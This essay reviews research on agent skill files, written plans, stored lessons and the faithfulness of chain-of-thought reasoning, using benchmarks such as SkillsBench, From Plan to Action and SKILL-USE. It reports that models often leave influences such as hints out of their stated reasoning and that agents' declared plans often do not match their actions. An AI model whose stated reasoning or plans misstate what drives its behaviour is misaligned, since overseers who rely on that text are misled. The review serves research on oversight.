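*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested skills written as instruction files on 87 computer tasks, such as finding flood risks in river data or scheduling a factory's machines. A program checks each result. The agent attempted the tasks with no skills, with curated skills that human reviewers had checked for errors, and with skills it wrote itself. In the last condition, one session read the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills to help.

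The current version of the benchmark reports these pass rates, in percent, for three agents that work through a computer's command line.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. An earlier version, from February 2026, found that self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average. That version used older models and slightly different tasks, and the agent was only asked to write down relevant procedures before starting. The larger drop in the later version therefore doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

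The current figures also don't cleanly measure how good the skills were. Li and colleagues examined a few runs from tasks with unusually large differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never listed, opened or mentioned the skills, so their content couldn't have affected the result. If this was typical, bad advice can't explain most of the loss for those two agents. With Claude Code, writing and solving took place within a single trial. In one case, the writer worked out a correct answer and saved it in a temporary folder, but its session used up the run before the solver produced anything.

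In another task, the solver did use its skill. The writer had stated that the coordinates of a 3D scan were in millimetres and had built the conversion into a script. The solver ran the script in both trials and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Someone who had read the file could have predicted this answer exactly, even though the file was a poor guide to the task. The maintainers later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, so it is debatable whether this was a mistake.

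The clearest success was an answer key for one task, which involved a web page whose layout jumps around. The writer listed in a file the exact components at fault and every label that the checking program looks for. The solver passed each time with this file and failed each time with the curated skill, but the file would be of no use for any other web page.

The curated skills are a demanding standard for comparison because they also fit their tasks closely, as Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. For a task about flooding at river stations, three skills together supply the data service to call, the source of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days of flooding. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and had agents search for their own. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2 percent of tasks when it was given the curated skills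 and 40.1 percent when it had to find them in the collection. With the curated skills removed from the collection, it passed 38.4 percent, only three points more than with no skills. Two other models did slightly worse with the remaining skills than with none.

Much of the benefit of curated skills therefore depends on a close fit to one task, not on knowledge that transfers widely. This doesn't explain why self-written skills did worse than no skills at all, since the agent also wrote those for the exact task.

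### Skills written after experience

A more serious objection to the SkillsBench result is that the agent writes its skills before it attempts the task, so it can't include anything it would learn by trying. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment problems, has the same limitation. Its agents must write a skill, reload it and solve the problem within 12 turns, and the skills usually don't help. The paper suggests that the skills might help if agents could keep, test and correct them over many tasks, which the benchmark doesn't allow.

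In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write each skill from records of five earlier attempts at a task, then had agents try the task again. Across all matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9 percent of the time with these skills and 59.1 percent without them. Agents given a cleaned-up record of the same attempts succeeded 55.9 percent of the time, so condensing the experience into a skill worked better than supplying it in full.

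The average gain is small, but the results differ greatly between good and bad source material. In tests of two agents on three sets of tasks, skills based on five successful attempts raised the success rate in all six combinations, and skills based on five failures lowered it in all six. With Codex on one set of command-line tasks, the rate was 59.4 percent without a skill, 75.5 percent with a skill drawn from successes and 51.6 percent with one drawn from failures. The model that writes the skill also needs to be told which attempts worked. In one test with three successes and two failures, hiding the outcomes lowered the later success rate from 74.6 to 40.0 percent.

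These skills work, but they show recurrence only in its narrowest form, a second attempt at the same task. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. Models wrote skills from software projects and long documents, and a different model then used them. Without skills, this second model solved 13.8 percent of the software tasks and 23.4 percent of the document tasks. With skills from five methods, the averages ranged from 10.8 to 14.4 percent on software tasks and from 21.4 to 25.0 percent on document tasks. Skills generally did worse when the model had to write them before it knew the tasks, which is when reusability matters most.

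Lin and colleagues report the most encouraging results. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, their agent succeeded 46.95 percent of the time without skills, 53.42 percent with skills it had written and 59.67 percent with human-written ones. Codex and Claude Code also gained from their own skills here, although Li and colleagues had found losses for both. The tests and notes that the MUSE system adds therefore can't be the only cause of the gains, and how researchers elicit the skills probably matters a great deal.

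Lin and colleagues also gave their agent's skills to a different agent, Hermes, which succeeded 51.90 percent of the time with them and 48.02 percent with human-written skills. Human-written skills had improved every agent by 10.8 to 13.7 points, so Hermes must have scored about 34 to 37 percent without skills. This is good evidence that the skills transfer between agents, because Hermes had no part in writing them and could benefit only from what was in the files.

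Later systems thus differ from LEGO-Prover and TroVE in that changing their skills changes results, even in another agent. But an overall success rate doesn't measure how many different tasks used each skill. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the counts that identified the single-use lemmas for each new library.

### What a written skill changes

To find out why skills help, Jiang and colleagues compared 528 sets of three runs at the same task, one with a skill, one with a record of earlier attempts and one with neither. A language model then classified how each skill affected its run. It labelled 65.7 percent of cases "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable sequence of steps, a checklist or a way to test its work. In only 4.5 percent did it conclude that the skill supplied missing knowledge. In the survey example, "run the check, then stop"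 would be an anchor, while "this company writes the day before the month" would be knowledge. A person checked how the researchers built their categories of success and failure, but these percentages depend on the language model's judgement.

Changes in the types of failure also suggest that the skills made agents more reliable at things they could already do some of the time. Failures to set up the computing environment fell from 5.3 percent of runs without a skill to 0.2 percent with one, and errors in output format fell from 7.4 to 3.2 percent. Errors in the underlying algorithm barely changed, from 8.3 to 7.4 percent.

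The low figure for knowledge may apply only to skills that a model distils from its own attempts, which can't easily contain facts it never came across. Curated skills often supply such facts. On a flood-risk task, a curated skill specified the statistical distribution that American hydrologists use as standard, and average success across models rose from 1.9 to 68.5 percent. This could partly explain why skills written by people help more than those that models write for themselves.

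An anchor is close to what people mean by a step, and it is easy to read. It is harder to tell from the text which steps matter, because the agent might have taken many of them anyway. Knowing which skill an agent opened also doesn't help much in predicting whether it will succeed. Jiang and colleagues gave agents collections of skills that always included the right one for the task. As the collections grew from 5 skills to 100, the right skill's share of all opened skills fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent, but task success rose from 36.4 to 39.3 percent. Agents opened many files, and related skills may have helped almost as much as the intended one.

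Skills can also cause failures. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, compared runs that differed only in the available skills and confirmed 307 cases of harm. In 125 cases, the agent failed a task it had solved without the skill or with a similar one. In the other 182, it succeeded but took more time and used more text, at least one of which more than doubled. Most of the skills were curated or public, so the study doesn't measure how often self-written skills do harm, but it shows how readable instructions go wrong.

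Only 2 of the 125 failures happened because the skill's description was misleading about when it applied. In 86, the skill was on topic but led the agent to do part of the task badly, leave part of it out or run out of time. One task required net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent that followed the skill did not multiply by 100. In another 24 cases, the agent produced a plausible file but put it in the wrong place. Someone who checks only whether a skill's name and description suit the task would therefore miss nearly all of these failures, as well as the problem with household IDs.

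The extra cost often came from advice that looks sensible. In 67 of the 182 expensive runs, the main cause was too much testing and checking after the work was done. For example, following an instruction to run every test before stopping can take longer than the task itself.

*Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) tested 31 public web development skills on 1,000 tasks. With four models, adding a skill lowered the average rate of success within two attempts by 1.3 to 4.2 percent. For some models, an unrelated skill of the same length caused most of the same loss, so the skill's content had little to do with it. For others, the content caused the loss and length had no effect. A drop in performance after loading a skill therefore does not prove that the agent followed its advice.

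### Useful skills that are hard to read

Language models don't always produce skills that people find easy to understand. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) used TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and crafts items in the right order. It gave a language model 50 recordings of people playing and asked it to write a Python function that splits any recording into subgoals. A second function checks whether the agent has reached a given subgoal. *SCOPE* then used the results to train two small networks, a "manager" that proposes subgoals and an "employee" that carries them out, without using the language model again.

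The SCOPE paper says that its method has "reduced explainability" and that the subgoals may be hard to interpret. A person can read the function that produces the subgoals line by line, but its output need not match the steps that a player would name. The trained system still succeeded 56 percent of the time and took three seconds per game. ADaPT, an agent in which a language model breaks down the task as it goes, succeeded 52 percent of the time and took 164 seconds per game. The two systems differ in much more than their subgoals, and only SCOPE trained on recordings of the game, so this comparison doesn't measure how readability affects performance. But SCOPE's results show that an agent can perform well with subgoals that its designers say may be hard to interpret.

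Well-organised files can also be of little use. Zhou and colleagues scored thousands of generated skills with automatic checks for features such as clear procedures, set-up instructions and links to the source material. The method with the highest average score, 59.1 out of 100, produced skills that did worse on average than no skills on both software and document tasks. The method with the lowest score, 44.6, had the best average success on both. These results don't support the idea that a well-organised file is likely to be effective. They don't show that poorly organised files work better either, because most of the differences in success were too small to be reliable.

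Skills that help agents are sometimes also easier for people to read. In SkillsBench, curated skills of short and medium length raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 percentage points, while the longest raised them by only 0.7. A person would probably prefer the shorter files too. However, only five tasks had skills in the longest group, and agents may do better with short files for reasons unrelated to human understanding. A long file takes up space in the context window that the agent needs for the task, but a person with plenty of time might learn more from it.

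## Whether the stated steps are the steps taken

People read an agent's plans and skill files to find out what it will do. This works only if the text is faithful, meaning that the agent's behaviour depends on it. A text can be easy to understand, or improve the agent's performance, without being faithful.

Suppose a household robot displays the plan "rinse the cup, dry it, put it away". If the robot puts the cup away wet, the plan is readable but not faithful. If the robot follows the plan and breaks the cup while drying it, the plan is faithful but not useful. If the robot works better whenever its display shows any text, even a row of asterisks, the plan is useful but the robot's behaviour doesn't depend on its content.

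Actions that match the stated plan don't show that the plan is faithful either, because a robot that always rinses, dries and stores cups would do so even if its display were blank. A test therefore has to measure both how well behaviour matches the text and, as in the control test, whether changing the text changes behaviour.

### Scoring a run against a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, did both with programming agents. The agents worked on real bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, using SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. The standard plan has four phases: navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction (writing a test that fails because of the bug), patch (editing the code) and validation (testing the fix). The researchers analysed 21,120 runs by four models under eight settings: the standard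 plan, no plan, and six variations that remove, add, reorder or repeat phases.

A program sorts the agent's actions into phases. Reading a file counts as navigation. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the agent first edits the code and as validation after that. Running the project's existing tests falls outside the standard plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions without seeing the program's labels, and agreement among the three sets of labels was 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

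People and software can therefore sort an agent's actions into human units almost identically. The labels depend on the kind of action and whether the agent has edited the code yet, so they also work for runs that depart from the plan. But the sample was fairly easy. It contained only the first action in each phase, with exactly four actions per run, so it seems to include only runs that went through all four phases.

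Liu and colleagues calculate three scores and combine them with a geometric mean:

coverage = plan phases that occur / all plan phases

order = longest set of phases that first occur in the planned order / all plan phases

fidelity = all plan phases / (all plan phases + other kinds of phase that occur)

overall = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrote a test at step 1, first read the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the edit at step 10. The plan's order was read, test, edit, validate, so the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so the order score is 3/4. If the other two scores are both 1, the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

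That score is generous for an agent that tried to reproduce a bug before looking at the code, had to keep rewriting its test and didn't fix the bug. In another example, the agent read some files, edited one and submitted the result. It skipped half the plan, so its coverage is 2/4. Its order score is also 2/4, because missing phases count against order. With perfect fidelity, its overall score is still 0.63.

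The table gives scores for runs in which the agent saw the standard plan again every five steps. The first three columns cover the runs that fixed the bug.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall, bug fixed | Overall, bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
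| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

When the plan appeared only once, DeepSeek-V3 followed it less closely, while the other models' scores stayed about the same. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also ran existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, especially on easy problems.

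Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. GPT-5 mini showed a weak opposite tendency, probably because it followed the plan more closely on hard problems.

### What happens when the plan changes

With no plan, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in order on most runs. GPT-5 mini went through some of them, often skipping reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code, patched it and stopped. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1.

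Devstral-small hardly needed the plan, although its actions covered the plan best. DeepSeek-R1's actions covered it worst, but its performance fell the most when the plan was removed. Comparing the plan with the agents' actions alone would therefore have ranked these two in the wrong order for how much they depended on it.

Changing a single phase of the plan had similar results. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway, but less consistently than with no plan, so the omission had some influence. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small tended to keep its usual order, and its order score in successful runs fell to 0.75. DeepSeek-V3 followed the new order more often, but this made no real difference to its success.

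Leaving validation out of the plan sharply reduced GPT-5 mini's success but had little effect on DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation when it has no plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. But part of the harm to DeepSeek-R1 had little to do with planning. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase, the model wrote its commands in the wrong format, and the system eventually ended the run. These crashes partly explain its low compliance in that setting.

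Adding sensible phases didn't reliably help. One variation added instructions to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and end. DeepSeek-V3 did noticeably worse with these instructions, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from the bug. Asking for a summary of changes at the end made little difference, except that DeepSeek-R1 again produced badly formatted commands, this time in 413 runs.

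On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that the models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13 percent lower on average across all settings. Agents gave up on reproduction early, and the DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. This comparison used only the 31 problems that at least one model could solve with the standard plan. Compliance might be lower still on the others.

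### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents follow plans they wrote themselves. They used three models on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result. It could see the plan but did not have to follow it.

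A program counted the plan's structure as preserved only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, though other actions could come in between. Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest percentage among the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
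| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

The paper's abstract gives a narrower range of 22 to 45 percent for three of the benchmarks. That range leaves out WebArena, where two models did better, and does not account for a 12 percent result on SWE-bench Verified.

Longer plans are harder to preserve partly because a single missed step counts as failure. If an agent had an 85 percent chance of keeping each step, it would preserve 44 percent of five-step plans and 23 percent of nine-step plans. On ALFWorld, though, the share of plans preserved falls almost to zero, so agents there must also be missing more individual steps. One possible reason is that they had only 24 actions per task.

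These percentages depend on what counts as keeping a plan, and people disagree about that. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

One run shows why it is difficult to judge whether an agent followed its stated plan. The agent planned to take a pillow to the sofa and then go back for a second one. It picked up the first pillow, immediately tried to take the second as well, apparently failed, and then moved the pillows one at a time. An observer could describe this as the planned order with a false start or as a departure from the plan. People can agree almost perfectly on what kind of action an agent is taking and still disagree about whether it followed its plan.

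### Enforcing the plan

Oota and colleagues also built four programs that control how the agent uses its plan. The predefined version follows a fixed plan. The sequential version revises the rest of the plan after each step. The hierarchical version divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. The search version writes up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a language model choose the most promising result. On ALFWorld, the success rates in percent were as follows.

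| Method | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan shown but not enforced | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
| Predefined | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Sequential | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| Hierarchical | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Search | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |

In the main result, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent with search, but the search version had about three attempts at every task. To test the effect of the extra attempts, the researchers gave an agent without a plan three attempts and the same kind of judge. Search still did better on ALFWorld, by 12 to 38 percentage points depending on the model, so extra attempts explain only part of the gain. The 92 percent also comes from using search on every task, but when DeepSeek-V4 chose its own type of plan for each task, it succeeded 72 percent of the time.

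The predefined version is the closest test of whether sticking to a plan helps, because it adds neither revision nor extra attempts. It raised success by 8 points for DeepSeek-V4, 1 point for Qwen3.6 and 36 points for Gemma-4. For DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, most of the improvement must come from other parts of the design.

Enforcement also guarantees that the agent receives the steps in order, whichever model it uses, because the surrounding program hands them out. Oota and colleagues therefore didn't score the enforced runs for plan structure. When an agent could have ignored its plan, a high compliance score is evidence only about the model tested, and researchers have to collect it again for each new model.

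The guarantee covers only how the program issues the steps. Agents finished every step within the action limit on 54 to 73 percent of ALFWorld tasks when using predefined plans, but on only 30 to 41 percent when using hierarchical plans. The model may also do something other than the current step, as when the robot still reached for the salad dressing after the bottle was gone.

### When it makes sense to depart from a plan

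An agent has a good reason to depart from a plan when it learns something the plan's author didn't know or has already achieved a step's purpose. For example, reproducing a bug helps locate it, but GPT-5 mini tended to skip this phase on easy problems, where the bug report often contains enough information to find the faulty code.

Following a step can also make an agent fail. Without the standard plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan, although only 4 to 16 of these successes held up when the researchers repeated the experiments. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write an incorrect test, which it then kept trying to satisfy. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues caution that the model may have seen some of these fixes in training, so skipping the test wasn't necessarily good judgement.

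How much an agent needs to adapt its plan depends on how much it knows at the start. In a simulated kitchen, an agent may have to plan before it knows whether the tomato is in the fridge or on the counter. All three of Oota's models did better on ALFWorld when they could revise a plan after each step than when they had to follow a fixed one. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the three did better with the fixed plan.

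Skipping validation is harder to justify, because an agent usually can't know that a patch works before testing it. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring compliance during a run for signs that something may be wrong, rather than maximising it as a score. An agent can also change course without making its stated plan misleading if it updates the plan first.

### Lessons that make little difference

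Many agents also store what they learned on earlier tasks. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents depend on this stored experience, using four systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks. The stored experience included both raw experience, which is step-by-step records of successful attempts at similar tasks, and condensed experience, which is short lessons drawn from past attempts, such as advice to check the exact name when search results are ambiguous.

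The researchers altered the raw records by deleting everything except the introductory line, shuffling the steps, or substituting records of unrelated tasks. They altered the lessons by deleting them, replacing them with irrelevant ones, corrupting parts of them, or replacing them entirely with meaningless symbols.

Changing the raw records usually lowered success considerably, while changing the lessons often had little effect. In one ALFWorld test with Qwen3-235B, agents normally succeeded 78.4 percent of the time. Their success rate fell to 47.8 percent when unrelated records replaced the original ones, but only to 77.6 percent when symbols replaced the lessons.

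The raw records might have kept the lessons from having an effect, so the researchers also tested ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, but replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or even meaningless symbols barely changed it. The text apparently helped for some reason other than its content.

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. First, many lessons are too vague for the current task or don't fit it. Second, models give lessons little weight. They estimated how strongly each part of the prompt affected the output, and the lessons consistently scored low, while the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers. Third, some tasks require little help from experience because the model's existing knowledge is enough. On two sets of questions that require combining several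 facts, changing either the lessons or the raw records made no consistent difference.

These results don't establish that the agents ignored their lessons, because most of the experiments measured success, not behaviour. If a change to the lessons makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its success rate stays the same even though it behaved differently on at least 20 tasks. An agent could also behave differently on a task and still get the same result.

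Some of Zhao's examples suggest that lessons do change behaviour. In one, an agent had to find the refund for a cancelled order. It recalled a lesson advising against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, skipped the details and answered incorrectly. Without the lessons, it opened the details and answered correctly. The researchers sorted such failures into three types: distraction from the goal, reliance on incorrect assumptions and jumping to conclusions. For the two Qwen3 models they analysed, distraction was the most common type on every group of website tasks.

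The corrupted lessons are also weaker evidence than the irrelevant lessons or the symbols. In the paper's example, markers replace a few words, but a reader can still tell that the agent should look up the exact name. An agent that behaved as before might therefore have understood the damaged text. The irrelevant lessons and the symbols don't have this problem, because they keep none of the original lesson's meaning. Those results are good evidence that the agents' overall success often didn't depend on the lessons' content, but they don't show whether individual actions did.

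Answering that question requires comparing runs. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) pairs a run with a skill and a run of the same task without it, divides both into events and phases, and classifies the differences. Such a comparison also needs pairs of runs under identical conditions, because a language model's behavior varies from run to run. Liu and colleagues found statistically significant differences in which bugs the agents fixed, even between repeated runs with the same plan.

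The low influence of lessons is compatible with the earlier finding that skills distilled from five attempts helped more than a cleaned-up record of those attempts. Those skills contained procedures for the same task, while ReasoningBank's lessons are a few sentences of general advice that must apply to other tasks. An agent can more easily act on "run this check before submitting" than on "refine the search if the results are unclear".

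### Opening a skill and following it

An agent that has seen only a skill's name and description must open the skill's file before it can follow the skill. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both opening and following, using 79 skills, 177 tasks and eight models. Each model ran in the agent programs Claude Code and Codex.

To avoid crediting agents for things they would have done anyway, the researchers looked for requirements that a strong model wouldn't meet without reading the skill. For example, a skill might require a limit on requests per user when a limit per internet address would be just as natural. They calculate a combined score as

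trigger × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary),

where trigger is 1 if the agent opens the skill and 0 otherwise, compliance is the weighted share of required actions it takes, and boundary is the weighted share of prohibitions it respects.

The best average score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 opened the right skill 97 percent of the time, so most of the loss came from not following it fully. The highest compliance among runs that opened the skill was 0.638. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code opened the skill on only 32 percent of tasks, but its compliance was 0.588 when it did.

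DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 59 percent should be compared with its compliance in runs where it didn't open the skill. Its average compliance across all runs was 43.9 percent. If both averages cover the same set of runs, it must have met about 37 percent of the requirements without opening the skill. In that case, the screening didn't remove everything an agent might do on its own, and the skill's influence is closer to 22 percentage points than to 59. Even this difference may be partly due to the kinds of task on which the agent opened the skill.

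How closely a model follows a skill can also depend on the software it runs in. Once GPT-5.5 had opened a skill, its compliance was 0.625 in Claude Code and 0.490 in Codex. A finding that a model follows written skills in one program may therefore not hold in another.

Partial compliance can be worse than ignoring a skill. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that opened a skill with runs of the same task and model that had no skills. Skill runs with combined scores below about 0.5 tended to do worse than the comparison runs, and those with higher scores tended to do better. Han and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit to the skill's tools or format and then not finish the procedure. In some cases, failure could also cause the partial compliance, since a run that goes wrong early may have no chance to complete the remaining steps.

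An agent can follow a skill's steps and still fail the task. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scored step-following and task success separately on tasks that agents rarely solve without the right skill. When agents had only the relevant skills available, Kimi-K2.6 scored 84 percent for following the key steps and solved 66 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 80 percent on both.

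They also found that an agent's steps provide information beyond whether it succeeded. Their Qwen3.5-9B model solved 14 percent of the tasks before training and 18 percent after training on successful runs. It solved 32 percent when they trained it only on successful runs that also used skills properly. Dropping the requirement that those runs follow the key steps reduced this to 16 percent.

### Written reasoning

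In the refund example, the agent wrote that it was acting on a stored lesson, which may or may not be true. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people can easily mistake this text for a record of how the model reached its decision.

One test adds a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the note, its stated reasoning has omitted an influence on its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20 percent of the time. Models trained to reason at length may still disclose such influences more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, although the comparison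 used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four methods that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023: asking for the answer before the reasoning, inserting mistakes, rewording the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless tokens. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may not have needed the written reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake. Replacing all of the reasoning avoids this ambiguity.

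These methods test for a different fault from the hint test. A model's answer may depend on every line of its reasoning even though the reasoning never mentions the hint that influenced the answer. The reasoning would then be faithful but incomplete, and a reader couldn't predict from it that removing the hint would change the answer.

Written reasoning affects the answer more on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This resembles Zhao's third explanation, since stored experience also had little influence when the model could answer from its own knowledge. The paper adds that most tests assess a whole response, so they don't establish which steps affected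 the answer.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They then removed these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The amount of overlap did not reliably predict this drop, so written reasoning can involve the same concepts as the answer without those concepts producing the answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal states with its written reasoning and finds that faithfulness is reflected in how meaning changes across layers, not in any single layer.

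*Position* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require access to the model's internals. The test builds a new prompt from the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. For example, if a robot writes that it is taking the long way round because a chair is blocking the corridor, someone can remove the chair. If the robot still takes the long way, the chair wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

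## Using skills to read, predict and correct an agent

Removing a chair to check a robot's explanation tests one sentence about one decision. A skill could be more useful to the person in charge, because what they learn about it applies whenever the agent uses it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot finding its way through a building. Most onlookers couldn't make sense of the forces at its joints, but they could follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and correct the robot at that level if it was heading for the wrong floor. A person could then use skills to read, predict or correct the robot's behaviour.

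Skills that people can recognize would also help them supervise and correct an agent. A robot might run only four skills while it fetches a cup, so one person could monitor them all. If the robot displays each skill's name before it starts moving, that person can step in before it does any harm. Klissarov and colleagues also compare skills to software modules, which programmers can repair one at a time. Repairing the skill "descend to the first floor" would help with every later errand that involves the stairs, whereas correcting one motor command would help only once.

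### Five premises

For a skill to work as a handle, five things must be true of it:

1. The agent's behaviour runs through the skill.
2. The skill keeps its meaning from one occasion to the next.
3. People can name it.
4. The name predicts what the skill will do.
5. Changing the skill changes the agent's behaviour as the name implies.

Requiring all five at once is demanding. If each holds for 80 percent of an agent's skills, independently of the others, all five hold for only about 33 percent. If they aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent.

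Behaviour may not run through the skills at all. A network that also sees the camera image can ignore the skill's code, as in the example of the full cup, and an agent with degenerate options may use one skill for everything. Designers can try to stop the image from overriding the code. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a strict version of this for models that write out their reasoning before they drive a car. The reasoning runs in a chain from a description of the scene to a justification and then a named manoeuvre, and the car's path may depend only on the manoeuvre:

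p(path | scene, all reasoning) = p(path | manoeuvre).

A car can't steer from the words "turn right" alone, because they don't contain the position of the kerb. The steering component also needs the camera image, so it could follow the image instead of the words. Overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" therefore doesn't guarantee a right turn, as it would if the words were the only input. The chosen manoeuvre can still determine what the car does, but the details of how it does it will always depend on other information.

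A skill's meaning can change between occasions, as the meanings of the Minecraft skill numbers did between episodes. This is a serious problem for any list of skill names based on a few recordings. However, the owner only needs the meaning to hold where the robot works, and researchers can measure whether it does. LSD's direction codes kept their meaning well outside the training area, so meanings can be stable at least for simple movements.

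People can name almost anything, even the sentences that a random direction in a network picks out, so a name alone is poor evidence that a skill matches a human concept. The evidence is stronger if several people name the skill separately and agree. Names may be unnecessary for some purposes, since the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without them. A person who works beside one robot for years might also learn its skills without naming them, but someone writing a safety rule has to describe the skill in words.

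Even a good name usually describes what a skill does in ordinary circumstances, but people need oversight most in unusual ones. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that opens only with a push and a jiggle. Someone who reads "open the door" will expect the door to open, but a rigid skill may fail. The remedy is to test names on unusual cases. Foutter and colleagues did this for driving with a set of edited scenes. A model they had trained to reason consistently was 1.6 times as responsive to the edits as a leading model.

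The evidence about control is mixed. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) altered the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy whose training was meant to make its actions depend on that reasoning. Deleting the text changed the gripper's command in 18.6 percent of cases, and replacing it with gibberish did so in 22.2 percent, so the text had some influence. But changing particular claims, such as which object to take, didn't move the arm in the direction the new text implied.

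*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found much better control. The researchers gave a robot policy an instruction that named the wrong thing, then replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to the wrong instruction. Corrupting the reasoning reduced success most in tasks where only language determined the goal, which may explain part of the conflict. Text can determine which of two cups a robot takes, but it may have little effect on a grasp that the camera image already determines.

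### The cup and the vase

A skill can satisfy all five premises and still do harm. Suppose the robot fetches the cup by sweeping its arm along the shelf, and knocks over a vase each time. Observers call the skill "fetch the cup" and correctly predict that the cup will arrive. When an engineer disables the skill, the cup stays where it is. The name correctly describes the effect people wanted, but leaves out the knocked-over vase.

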